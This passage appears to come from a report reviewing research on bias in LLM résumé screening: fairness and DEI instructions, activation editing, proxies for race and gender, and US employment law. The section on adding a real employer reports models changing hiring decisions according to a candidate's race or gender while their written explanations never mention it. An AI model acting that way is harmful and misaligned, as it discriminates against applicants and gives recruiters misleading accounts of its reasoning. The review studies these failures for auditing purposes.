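A model may also respond to diversity statements that the employer wrote for applicants rather than for the model. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the wording of job advertisements but not the models' instructions. They tested six small models that anyone can download and run, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

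The researchers wrote 20 pairs of advertisements, each pair for the same job. One version used inclusive phrases, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. The other emphasised polish, tradition and "cultural fit", terms that research on elite employers has linked to exclusion by race and class. Six models acted as recruiters and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate. The candidates' profiles were identical except for their stated race. The table gives the average scores across all six models.

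| Candidate's race | Inclusive wording | Exclusionary wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

With inclusive wording, White candidates scored 1.10 to 1.29 points below the other groups. Most of the models showed this pattern, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi call "prosocial overcorrection". The largest gap was 2.03 points, in Gemma 3.

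They also conclude that exclusionary wording penalises non-White candidates, because their scores fell the most. But White candidates still had the lowest average under that wording, 0.09 points below Black candidates. The exclusionary advertisements therefore lowered Black candidates' scores more than White candidates' scores, which almost closed the gap between them. Only Mistral clearly favoured White candidates under this wording, by 1.27 points, and an employer who looked only at the average across models would miss this.

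The recruiter test had no neutral advertisement, so it can't show whether the inclusive wording created the advantage for non-White candidates or the exclusionary wording removed an existing one. The models judged whether a job suited a candidate, which is a different task from screening. If an employer welcomes underrepresented applicants, a model might reasonably recommend it more strongly to a Black candidate without thinking that candidate better qualified. The profiles were also short, which probably made race more prominent than it would be in a full résumé.

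These results matter to an employer who plans to use a DEI instruction, although they do not measure the effect of one. In résumé screening, the model usually receives the advertisement together with the instruction and the résumé, so an inclusive statement in the advertisement may shift the model's scores even before the employer adds a DEI instruction. Kitahara and Yamaguchi did not test the statement and the instruction together, so it is unknown whether the effects would add up.

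### Bias or remedy

Kitahara and Yamaguchi use "overcorrection" as a description, not a moral judgment, because researchers disagree about whether a preference for historically marginalised groups is a bias or a remedy.

Those who call the newer preference for Black candidates a bias hold that each applicant is entitled to equal treatment. Gao and colleagues take this view of their own results, arguing that a screening model should not systematically favour any group and that this preference is no more acceptable than the older one for White candidates. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, included the same principle in one of the instructions they tested, which warned the model that favouring candidates by race in either direction could replace one bias with another. They had reason to include the warning, because the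 gaps that appeared when they added realistic employer details favoured Black and female candidates.

Those who call it a remedy cite disadvantages outside the single hiring decision. In July 2026 Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the US House education and workforce committee, defended federal guidelines on affirmative action, saying that for nearly 50 years they had shown employers how to address "race and gender imbalances" and protected Americans from discrimination (Committee on Education and Workforce Democrats, 2026). Supporters can also point to the audits of human employers, who still contact fewer applicants with Black names and far fewer with disabilities. If other employers continue to discriminate, these applicants remain at a disadvantage overall even if one firm treats everyone equally.

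Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge fairness by one decision or by a person's chances across the whole labour market. Suppose half of employers have a 4-point callback gap against disabled applicants and the other half use a model with a 4-point gap in their favour. If everyone applies to both kinds of employer equally often, disabled applicants receive as many callbacks as anyone else. But every employer is still biased, and each denies some people an interview because of something irrelevant to the job.

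Someone who supports a remedy may still object to leaving it to a language model. An employer with an affirmative action plan can choose a target, check its progress and stop when it gets there. Nobody chose the 3-point advantage for Black names in Llama-3.1-8B, or its near absence in Llama-3.3-70B from the same company. A DEI instruction with no target would add another shift of unknown size. It could also fail to help the people who need it most. Even with a DEI instruction, GPT-4 still ranked the résumés that mentioned depression or autism last most of the time.

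Better recognition of merit is the only kind of improvement both sides could welcome. If a model overlooks strong disabled candidates, correcting this would help them without giving an advantage to weaker ones.

### What US law allows

American law treats a preference for disabled people differently from one based on race or sex. People without a disability cannot use the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main federal disability law, to claim that an employer discriminated against them for not being disabled. Congress added this rule in 2008, and it appears in the U.S. Code's *Miscellaneous Provisions* (2023). An employer whose model over-corrects in favour of disabled applicants therefore faces no claim of "reverse" discrimination under the ADA.

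The clause protects the employer only from claims by people without a disability, so it would not stop an applicant with depression from bringing a case if the model favoured deaf applicants but kept rejecting people with depression.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, sex and several other characteristics, and has no similar exception. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces it, says that the law protects all racial and ethnic groups and both sexes equally. In guidance quoted by the law firm Proskauer, the agency says that "there is no such thing as 'reverse' discrimination; there is only discrimination." The EEOC's shorter *What To Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work* explains that a DEI practice may be unlawful if race or sex is even part of the reason for an employment decision. Such decisions include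 choosing whom to interview, which screening models help employers do.

The wording of a disability instruction therefore matters, because one that also mentions diversity in general could shift a model's decisions by race or sex. If it did, the ADA clause would be no defence against a claim under Title VII. The paragraph that Glazko and colleagues gave GPT-4 referred both to disability justice and to diversity and inclusion in general, but they tested only disability, so they could not tell whether it had this effect.

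A gap that looks small in points may also be large enough to attract legal attention. US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule to flag a selection process for a closer look when one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Kitahara and Yamaguchi recommend checking models against this rule. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku selected about 28% of women and 22% of men, so the men's rate was about 79% of the women's, just below the threshold. The 3-point race gap in Llama-3.1-8B is well within the rule because that model selected a larger share of all candidates. However, an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on such differences in outcomes.

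The federal government has become more hostile to preferences based on race and sex. In a joint announcement with the EEOC, the Justice Department said the spread of DEI had not changed longstanding bans on using race or sex in employment decisions. The department later accused the EEOC itself of breaking civil rights law with guidelines that pressured employers to consider race, CBS News reported in *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*.

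On June 30, 2026, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action and a related section of its compliance manual. According to *US federal*, a briefing from the law firm DLA Piper (Djuric, 2026), the documents had explained when employers could adopt such measures and rely on a good-faith defence. The EEOC said they conflicted with recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, which concerned how Title VII applies to people of any group.

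J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that the withdrawal does not reverse the Supreme Court's decisions in *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), which allowed certain voluntary affirmative action plans. But those plans had defined aims and limits, which a general DEI sentence in a prompt lacks, so an employer would be unwise to assume that the decisions protect its use.

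The EEOC's priorities have changed too. In *The EEOC Is Failing Workers While Hunting for Discrimination Claims*, a critical article in *The Nation*, Covert (2026) reports that investigators are quickly closing other discrimination complaints so they can look for the cases the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, most wants to pursue, especially claims from White men. An employer whose instruction creates a gap in favour of women or Black applicants may therefore face a greater risk of federal action than it would have a few years ago.

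A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality, and it named DEI as an example of the dogmas that developers should not build into them. The order governs federal purchasing and does not forbid private employers to write DEI instructions, but Title VII still applies to the hiring decisions that follow.

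## Whether the effect holds across résumés, employers and models

Recruiters have to remember what they learned in a course on bias when the next vacancy opens, and changes in attitude tend to fade over the months after the course. A language model doesn't rely on memory in this way because it receives the instruction again with every résumé.

For a person, durability is how well the effect of training lasts from the course to the hiring decision, while for a model it is how well the effect of an instruction holds when the rest of the input or the model itself changes. An employer may, for example, start hiring for another kind of job, add a description of the company, ask for a score instead of a yes or no, let a conversation get longer, or switch to a newer version of the model.

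Suppose a model favours women by 2 points in a short test, and a neutrality instruction removes the gap. A firm then adds its own company description, and the gap without the instruction grows to 9 points. If the instruction still removes 2 points, a gap of 7 remains, even though the instruction works as well as before. A gap could also remain because the instruction has stopped working. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to test the model with and without the instruction in both settings.

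### Early tests with short prompts

The first results suggested that adding a sentence or two to the prompt might be enough to prevent bias. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave Anthropic's Claude 2.0 paragraph-long scenarios that called for a decision about a person, for example in hiring or lending. When they added a neutrality instruction, the gaps between groups fell almost to zero. One of their instructions told the model not to discriminate against historically disadvantaged groups or in their favour. They noted that they had not tested longer documents or dialogues, and a real job application is much longer than a paragraph.

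The main experiment in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023) is weak evidence that instructions work, although researchers also cite the paper as early support for this. The team asked GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Claude whether each of 334 résumés suited a job category, and gave every résumé four names that signalled different combinations of race and gender. The question contained no fairness instruction, and the models already showed no detectable gap by race or gender for an instruction to remove. The team also had only 102 to 120 résumés for each job category, so they could easily have missed a gap of 2 or 3 points.

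The same experiment did find large gaps on other characteristics. Claude accepted fewer suitable résumés from women who mentioned a long maternity leave or a pregnancy, and the difference often exceeded 30%. Veldanda and colleagues then had each model summarise the résumés and judge the summaries instead. Only one significant gap remained, even though Claude's summaries usually still mentioned the pregnancy. This change removed most of the measured bias without any instruction about fairness, so a gap can depend heavily on how the employer sets up the task.

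### Adding a real employer

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tested whether neutrality instructions still work when the prompt resembles a real firm's. They used up to 120 of the information-technology résumés from the same collection and gave each one White and Black, male and female names. The model had to decide whether to interview each candidate, answering yes or no. The simple prompt contained little more than the résumé and a fairness instruction. The realistic prompt also named Meta as the employer, gave the job's locations and included text about the company's culture from its careers site.

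The table shows the race gap in each setting, calculated from the published figures as an average over four fairness instructions. The last column shows the result of internal editing, a different remedy that the researchers could apply only to models with public weights.

| Model | Simple setting | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and internal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 for Black names | 8.9 for Black names | n/a |
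| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 for Black names | 8.4 for Black names | n/a |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 for Black names | 6.6 for Black names | n/a |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 for Black names | 11.6 for Black names | 0.6 for White names |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.7 for White names | 10.3 for Black names | 0.2 for Black names |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 for Black names | 3.8 for Black names | 0.5 for Black names |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 for Black names | 2.1 for Black names | 0.5 for White names |

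An employer who tested Mistral with a short prompt would have seen a racial gap of about 2 points, but the gap in actual use would have been almost 12. The gender gaps also grew, but they were generally smaller and favoured women. Even in the simple setting, GPT-4o favoured women by an average of 3.8 points. Other audits of recent models have found the same lean towards women and Black candidates.

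### Differences between the four instructions

Karvonen and Marks wrote or borrowed four instructions of different lengths. The next table gives the race gap across the same seven models under each instruction when the prompt included details about Meta. All the gaps favoured Black candidates.

| Instruction | What it told the model | Average gap, in points | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
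| Legal reminder | Discrimination by race, gender or pregnancy is illegal | 7.7 | 1.3 to 14.4 |
| Two-way warning, from Tamkin and colleagues | Do not discriminate against any group or in its favour | 6.4 | 1.8 to 10.8 |
| Hidden-assumptions check | Question requirements that may exclude protected groups for no good reason | 7.0 | 0.4 to 14.9 |
| Equity statement | Judge only job-relevant evidence, because favouring any race creates a new bias | 8.4 | 2.8 to 13.0 |

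The equity statement, the longest and most explicit text, had the highest average gap. The averages are too close to show that it was the worst, but there is no sign in them that a more detailed instruction works better. No instruction did best in every model. GPT-4o's gap was 1.3 points with the legal reminder and 9.6 with the hidden-assumptions check, while Gemini's was 6.3 with the reminder and 5.4 with the check. Each figure is based on fewer than 250 decisions per group, so some of this variation is chance.

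Despite its name, the equity statement is a neutrality instruction. The hidden-assumptions check is closest to a DEI aim because it instructs the model to reconsider requirements that might exclude some groups. But it doesn't instruct the model to value diversity or support disadvantaged candidates.

The published results also include no condition without a fairness instruction, so they don't measure the instructions' effect. Meta's details may have created a gap of, for example, 15 points that the instructions cut to 9, or the instructions may have had no effect. The experiment shows that a large gap can remain despite a neutrality instruction, which is what an employer most needs to know, but it does not show that the instruction is useless.

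### A strict quota and a request for reasons

When the prompt included Meta's details, asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the verdict shrank the race gap. Karvonen and Marks describe the bias as eliminated, but GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by an average of 3.8 points.

The researchers then added an interview quota. They told the models that the job had attracted more than 200 applicants, that the firm could interview only 10, and that they should accept roughly the top 10%. The race gaps rose to between 4.6 and 7.8 percentage points on average, even though the models were still giving reasons. With the hidden-assumptions check, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White ones. Black candidates were therefore twice as likely to get an interview, although the gap of 6.3 points was smaller than some of the others.

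Which models looked worst varied with the employer description. Gemma-2 27B had the smallest race gap with Meta's details (2.1 points), but its gap was 5.3 points with General Motors' details and the quota. Gemma-3 12B's gap fell from 10.3 points to 5.3. The General Motors test changed both the company and the selectivity, so it can't show which caused the changes. An audit for one employer is still a poor guide to how the same model will behave for another.

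Meta praises a range of backgrounds and voices on its careers page, which might have pushed the models towards Black and female candidates. To check, the researchers deleted the section with most of the diversity language and tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini again. The gaps stayed about the same size. They also found gaps in the same direction when they used a description of the software company Palantir and a job in Texas, though Palantir also says in that description that it welcomes people from many backgrounds. Diversity language does not explain most of the effect here, but the results with inclusive job advertisements suggest it may matter in other models.

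A recruiter also could not have spotted the problem by reading the models' explanations. The researchers searched them by keyword and had GPT-4o review them, and neither check found any mention of race or gender. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a test where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the name. In one case, its explanation for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that her technical skills from government work were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in government and the military.

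These results all cover one occupation, and the prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions a real firm would use. Adding that detail could make names matter less or change the gaps in some other way.

### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

Besides instructing models to ignore group membership, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information that a model would need to take it into account. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Many concepts, including group membership, correspond to a direction in these numbers, and the activations for text about one group lie further along it than those for text about another. The researchers edited the activations in four steps.

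1. They gave the model short scenarios from the collection by Tamkin and colleagues that signalled different groups, and averaged the activations for each group separately.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number in the result by its usual variation, and scaled the whole list to a length of one. This gave a direction, *u*, that runs from one group towards the other.
3. They measured how far along *u* each group's average lay and took the midpoint, *b*.
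4. While the model screened résumés, they moved every activation to that midpoint along *u*.

If *v* is the original activation, the edited one is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

where *v* · *u* is the position of *v* along the direction. Suppose the average is 2 for White names and 6 for Black names, so that the midpoint is 4. A résumé with a position of 7 moves to 4, and one with a position of 1 also moves to 4. The rest of each activation stays as it was. The researchers did this in every layer, for both race and gender, and did not change the model's weights.

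The edit worked better than the instructions alone. Averaged over the four instructions, it brought every gap below 2.5 points and most below 1. Unlike the instructions, it also held up when the setting changed. It worked on résumés even though the researchers had found the directions with short scenarios in a different format.

There are some exceptions to the averages. With the hidden-assumptions check, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 3.6 points before the edit and 5.4 points after it. A firm uses one instruction at a time, so it would get that instruction's result, not the average.

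The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A simpler method, which set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit can also change how selective a model is. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and about 67% of both afterwards. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But equal treatment alone would not require raising both groups' acceptance rates above the favoured group's original 59%. An employer would have to check whether the extra candidates were good enough.

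Most employers cannot use this method on the best models because it needs access to activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give API customers. The experiment also covered only race (Black and White candidates) and gender (men and women). Disability would be harder, because GPT-4 treated deafness, autism and depression very differently, and one direction for "disability" might not capture all of them. The researchers suggest editing several related directions at once but did not test this.

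### The same résumés with and without an instruction

Hoffstedde and colleagues had five models score the same Japanese résumés with and without a neutrality instruction, a comparison the Meta experiment lacked. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They evaluated each résumé for a senior role (finance manager or doctor) and a junior role (secretary or nurse) at an invented Japanese company. With 24 names and three conditions, this came to 43,200 requests.

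Women scored 0.16 points higher on average, equivalent to one extra point for about one woman in six. This gap appeared in both finance and healthcare and for all four roles. Women also scored 0.14 points higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although men hold most management posts in Japan. The researchers suggest that the models applied a general preference for diversity instead of knowledge about Japanese firms.

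The next table gives the effect for four of the models as *d*<sub>z</sub>, the average difference between the female and male versions divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Positive values favour women, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Without instruction | With neutrality instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 (0.30 to 0.46) | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.37) |
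| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 (0.23 to 0.39) | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.32) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 (-0.01 to 0.15) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.21) |

Without the instruction, the effect in Claude was 0.34. Even with the instruction, women had a significant advantage in all five models, including Llama, which had shown no significant gap without it.

In the main statistical model, the instruction changed women's advantage by -0.023 points, with an interval from -0.068 to 0.021. It may therefore have removed up to about two-fifths of the gap, or slightly widened it. This result rules out the near-complete success seen in the early tests, but not a modest benefit. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording. Results varied between instructions in the Meta experiment, which suggests that another wording might have done better or worse.

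The résumés were also only partly Japanese. The researchers had Claude convert American résumés into the standard Japanese format, so the careers described were still American. This makes the cultural-fit scores less realistic, but it does not bias the comparison between men and women, because both versions of each résumé had the same text.

### Removing names and other signs

If a model does not reliably ignore names, an employer can delete them from résumés. When Hoffstedde and colleagues did this, almost all of women's advantage disappeared. The design guaranteed that result, because the male and female versions were identical without the name and any remaining difference could only be noise. A little noise did remain, with about 17% of the identical pairs receiving different scores even at the least random setting.

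Real résumés can signal race through details other than names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added a line about an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt included Meta's details and the fairness instructions, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. The colleges also differ in prestige, but internal editing based on names alone removed most of the gap, which suggests that the models were inferring race. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit left a gap of 2.1 points in favour of the mostly White colleges.

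Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, studied such proxies in much more detail. They wrote 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore, then added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with a particular ethnicity and gender. One version might list Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Tamil and a classical Indian dance. They tested the resulting 4,000 variants, which covered eight groups, on 18 models.

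The models could easily identify candidates' ethnicity and gender, scoring at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. In a closer test of Gemini 3 Flash, listed languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. Gender was harder to hide because activities, volunteering and hobbies each added some information, so an employer who deleted one of these would still leave the others.

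The proxies also affected the rankings, with Chinese men highest overall and Indian and Malay candidates tending to be lowest. When each candidate competed against the same résumé without the proxies, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. About three-quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese, so the models favoured the majority. A firm that relied on American audits and expected the models to favour minorities would have corrected in the wrong direction.

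These differences may overstate the problem in ordinary résumés. Tan and colleagues chose strongly stereotyped details and put several in each résumé, and belonging to a robotics club may be a slight qualification for some jobs. However, the ranking of the groups was similar in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. When only the stated language differed, the Chinese version won most often in all four models tested, although none of the jobs explicitly required a language.

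They tested only a request to explain each decision, not a fairness instruction. On average, this request slightly increased the difference between the groups that fared best and worst, from 0.065 to 0.072 in direct comparisons and from 0.063 to 0.072 in shortlisting. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically clear overall direction. Asking for reasons had reduced the gaps in the Meta experiment, so its effect does not carry over reliably from one test to another.

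### Why removal is harder for disability

An employer can delete names from résumés without losing any information about whether candidates can do the job. Deleting signs of disability can remove such information, because they are often part of a qualification. In the GPT-4 experiment, a filter that deleted the award and the other three added items would hide the disability, but it would also remove some of the candidate's achievements.

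If the filter deleted only the word "autism" and left the award, the edited line would be inaccurate and could make the award look more prestigious, as Glazko and colleagues feared. An organisation's name may still reveal the disability. The filter would also have to rewrite part of the work history of a candidate who has worked for a deaf charity or taken two years off for treatment, and an unexplained gap may look worse than an explained one.

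Employers can easily keep a disclosure form away from the model, but the résumé itself may reveal a disability, for example by listing a disability-related award. The model should process that information and give the achievement its proper weight. Removing names doesn't achieve this, and neither does an instruction to ignore disability, because a model that gave no weight to anything connected with disability would also give none to the award.

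### Candidates the model never sees

A fairness instruction also cannot help candidates who are rejected before their résumés reach the language model. Some employers first use an embedding model, which turns the job advertisement and each résumé into lists of numbers and ranks the résumés by how closely they match. This kind of model compares texts and does not carry out written requests, and only the top-ranked candidates go on to the language model.

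In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. They took the five best-matching résumés for each job and changed the name on each to one that signalled another race or gender. On average, about 46% of the changed résumés fell out of the top five. The models favoured different groups. Among the top 10% of résumés, White women most often had the largest share with Cohere's model, and White men most often did with Mistral's.

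Much of this may be instability rather than a preference for any group. Seshadri and colleagues also introduced ten small typing errors or replaced the line breaks with spaces, and these changes sometimes moved résumés about as much as a new name did. They conclude that some apparent unfairness comes from models reacting too strongly to any small change. A fairness instruction does not address that problem, even when a model can process it.

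### Whether a prompt changes the underlying bias

An instruction doesn't change a model's weights, so the model's original tendencies remain and may still affect its answers while the instruction is in place. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Mistral 7B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Llama 3. The models read sentences that mentioned two people by occupation and had to decide which one a pronoun referred to, so the study didn't test hiring decisions.

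For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They used first the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations, then its answers to ordinary prompts. The two sets of biases had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern, and a model that connected carpenters with men before prompting still did so afterwards.

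They then tried several ways to reduce the bias. The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. A bias of zero would mean the pronoun's gender made no difference.

| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation with underlying bias |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to reduce bias | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| A debiasing instruction | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Model explains the stereotypes, then answers | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| Model first answers with neutral placeholders | 5.7% | 0.69 |
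| Statement that all workers fit the opposite stereotype | 18.1% | -0.62 |
| Statement that most workers fit the opposite stereotype | 9.3% | -0.47 |

The plain debiasing instruction, which most resembles the fairness paragraphs in hiring studies, made little difference. The placeholders worked much better in this model, but in the other three the correlation stayed at 0.88 or higher. Adding irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" as a control left the bias close to its original level.

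For hiring, the size of the remaining gap matters more than the correlation. If an instruction halved the bias for every occupation, the average bias would fall by half, but the correlation would still be 1 because the pattern would be the same. A prompt can therefore reduce bias even when the correlation is high. The opposite-stereotype statements reversed many of the biases, so their negative correlation is closer to over-correction than to fairness.

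Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to such prompts, but the results from their four models only loosely support this. Llama 3 70B had the highest reasoning score, yet the placeholders weakened its correlation less (to 0.88) than the smaller Llama's (to 0.69). All four models are also well behind current ones, so the results show how a prompt can fail but are weaker evidence of how often this happens today.

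### What this means for DEI instructions

None of these experiments tested a DEI instruction in hiring. Tamkin, Karvonen, Hoffstedde and their colleagues tested neutrality instructions. Sivakumar and colleagues tested general debiasing prompts on a task other than hiring. The experiments described here from the remaining studies tested no fairness instruction.

There is much less direct evidence on whether the effect of DEI instructions holds across résumés, employers and models. The GPT-4 experiment on disability kept the person, the job and the model the same, so it could not test this. Gerszberg and colleagues covered more models and occupations, but the apparent effect of their DEI sentence depended on whether they asked about hiring or pay.

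A DEI instruction might be more durable than a neutrality instruction in that the direction of its effect could be fairly stable. To follow a neutrality instruction, a model has to disregard a name it has already processed, which the models did badly. To follow a DEI instruction, it has to take group membership or the value of diversity into account, and models respond readily to such signs.

The size of the effect may vary. A DEI instruction sets no target, so the model may give diversity more or less weight depending on the job description, the company and the number of places. If a company description alone can move the race gap by 8 or 9 points even with a neutrality instruction, an employer has little basis for assuming that a DEI instruction will produce the same shift everywhere. Testing this would require repeating the Meta experiment with a DEI instruction, with a neutrality instruction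 and with no instruction.

### New model versions and long conversations

An employer can keep the same instruction for years while the model behind it changes. In an experiment by Karvonen and Marks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told to accept about the top 10% of applicants but accepted between 52% and 71%, depending on race and the fairness instruction. Given the same quota, its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, rejected nearly everyone. The researchers had to write a milder quota, with 20 interviews instead of 10, to raise its acceptance rate to 39%. The same wording can therefore have very different effects in successive models from one company, although the wording in this case set a quota and was not a fairness instruction.

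An employer who upgraded to a newer version of a model might also see a larger or smaller gap, depending on the prompt. When the prompt included Meta's details, the average race gap was 2.1 points in Gemma-2 27B and 3.8 in Gemma-3 27B. When it included General Motors' details and the quota, the gap was 5.3 points in the older model and 2.5 in the newer one.

Some providers offer dated versions of a model, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that Karvonen and Marks used. An employer who stays with one version can avoid unannounced changes until the provider retires it. The employer then needs to audit the new model with and without the instruction, because it may start with a different gap and respond differently to the same instruction.

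The instruction may also have less effect in long conversations. In the résumé experiments by Karvonen and Marks and by Hoffstedde and colleagues, the model judged each candidate in a fresh request, with the instruction close to the résumé. A recruiter who works in a chat window may write the instruction once and then paste in fifty résumés, with comments on each. By the end, the instruction is a small part of the input and far from the latest résumé, and the input also includes the model's earlier verdicts and the recruiter's reactions to them. If the recruiter has praised three men in a row, that praise may influence the next verdict more than a paragraph about fairness at the top of the conversation.

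Tan and colleagues also tested single requests, and they caution that models may behave differently in interactive use and in later versions. A researcher could measure the effect of conversation length by submitting the same pair of résumés at the start of a conversation and again after fifty others, with and without the instruction. An employer can avoid most of the problem by having the software start a new conversation for each applicant and send the instruction every time.

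## Does the record of training predict what instructions do?

An employer who has paid for diversity courses for years, with little to show for them, may expect just as little from a paragraph about diversity in a model's prompt. That expectation rests on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Diversity training changes hiring behaviour only slightly, or only for a short time.
2. A DEI instruction resembles training in the respects that explain this.
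3. Therefore, a DEI instruction will also have a small or short-lived effect on a model's decisions.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. A course and a prompt may cover the same subject in much the same words, but that matters only if they also fail for the same reasons. If a drug fails in a trial because patients forget to take their pills, doctors learn little about how it would work in a drip. Even if premise 2 is false, instructions could still fail for other reasons.

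### Courses and reminders

The evidence on general courses mostly supports premise 1. The average effect was close to zero in the few workplace studies that did not rely on employees' self-reports of their behaviour. The hour-long course that Chang and colleagues tested did not consistently change the behaviour of men or White employees. The main exception is the habit-breaking programme, after which university departments hired more women.

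A message that reaches managers just as they open a set of applications is a closer match for an instruction, and the premise is weaker for such messages. Arslan and colleagues tested a video of this kind, which raised the share of vacancies with a woman on the shortlist by 3 percentage points, with no clear sign of fading at later vacancies. A defender of the argument can reply that 3 points is still small, that the rise in women hired could be chance, and that most of the effect on hiring came from one country.

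A 3-point change could matter, because the racial gap in callbacks at large American employers is about 2 points. A reminder that changed callbacks as much as the video changed shortlists could close that gap or even reverse it. The record therefore gives reason to expect little from general courses, but it does not show that a timely reminder is too weak to matter.

### Forgetting and distance from the decision

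The simplest explanation for why the effects of training fade is that people forget what they were taught. This has no direct equivalent in a model that receives its instruction with every résumé. The closest case is a long conversation in which the instruction appears far above the latest résumé, and an employer can avoid that.

Instructing a model also removes the delay between a course and a hiring decision, but the guidance can still differ in content from the case at hand. A recruiter may learn about bias from a tidy classroom example and fail to recognise it in a messy application. Something similar happened in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, where the race gaps grew once the prompt described a real employer. This suggests that an effect in one setting may not carry over to another, but it gives no reason to expect the effect to be brief.

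### Resentment and backlash

Some managers resist diversity training because they feel controlled, and Kalev and Dobbin found the worst results after compulsory training about the law. If models reacted the same way, instructions that stress the law should work less well than others. The Meta experiment allows a rough check. Of its four fairness texts, the two that stressed the law left slightly smaller race gaps on average than the two that did not. The differences are small, and Karvonen and Marks did not design the experiment to compare legal with other wording, but the results show no sign of a backlash against legal pressure.

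Instructions can still shift a model's answers in the opposite direction to the one intended. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), researchers added cues to prompts that favoured one answer or another and checked whether the model moved away from the favoured answer. On BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social stereotypes, GPT-5.2 without reasoning did this in 73% of the cases where a cue had a significant effect, while DeepSeek did so in almost none.

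In triage questions, cues that pushed a model away from the option it already preferred backfired 26% of the time, twice as often as cues that pushed towards it. This looks much like the human pattern, in which pressure works worst on those who disagree. But the large difference between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek suggests that backfiring depends on how developers built and trained each model. The cues were also not DEI instructions.

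An overcorrection can also look like defiance. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether models side with the user in a dispute. Most instructions against doing so reduced GPT-4.1's bias only slightly, but telling it not to be sycophantic made it side against the user by 5.94 logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a difference of 5.94 means the odds differ by a factor of about 380. The smaller model Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoured the user whatever the instruction.

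Another possible mechanism is that an instruction draws attention to what it forbids. People who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports a similar rebound in language models, which became more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it. The paper traces the effect to a small set of components in the models' middle layers that strengthened the forbidden word after earlier layers had suppressed it. A neutrality instruction that names race could in principle affect a hiring decision in the same way, but the experiment did not test decisions.

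None of these mechanisms requires resentment. If managers resent a diversity course, a firm can make it voluntary or explain how diversity helps the business, but if an instruction backfires in a model, the firm has to reword it and run the test again.

### Whether "voluntary" means anything for a model

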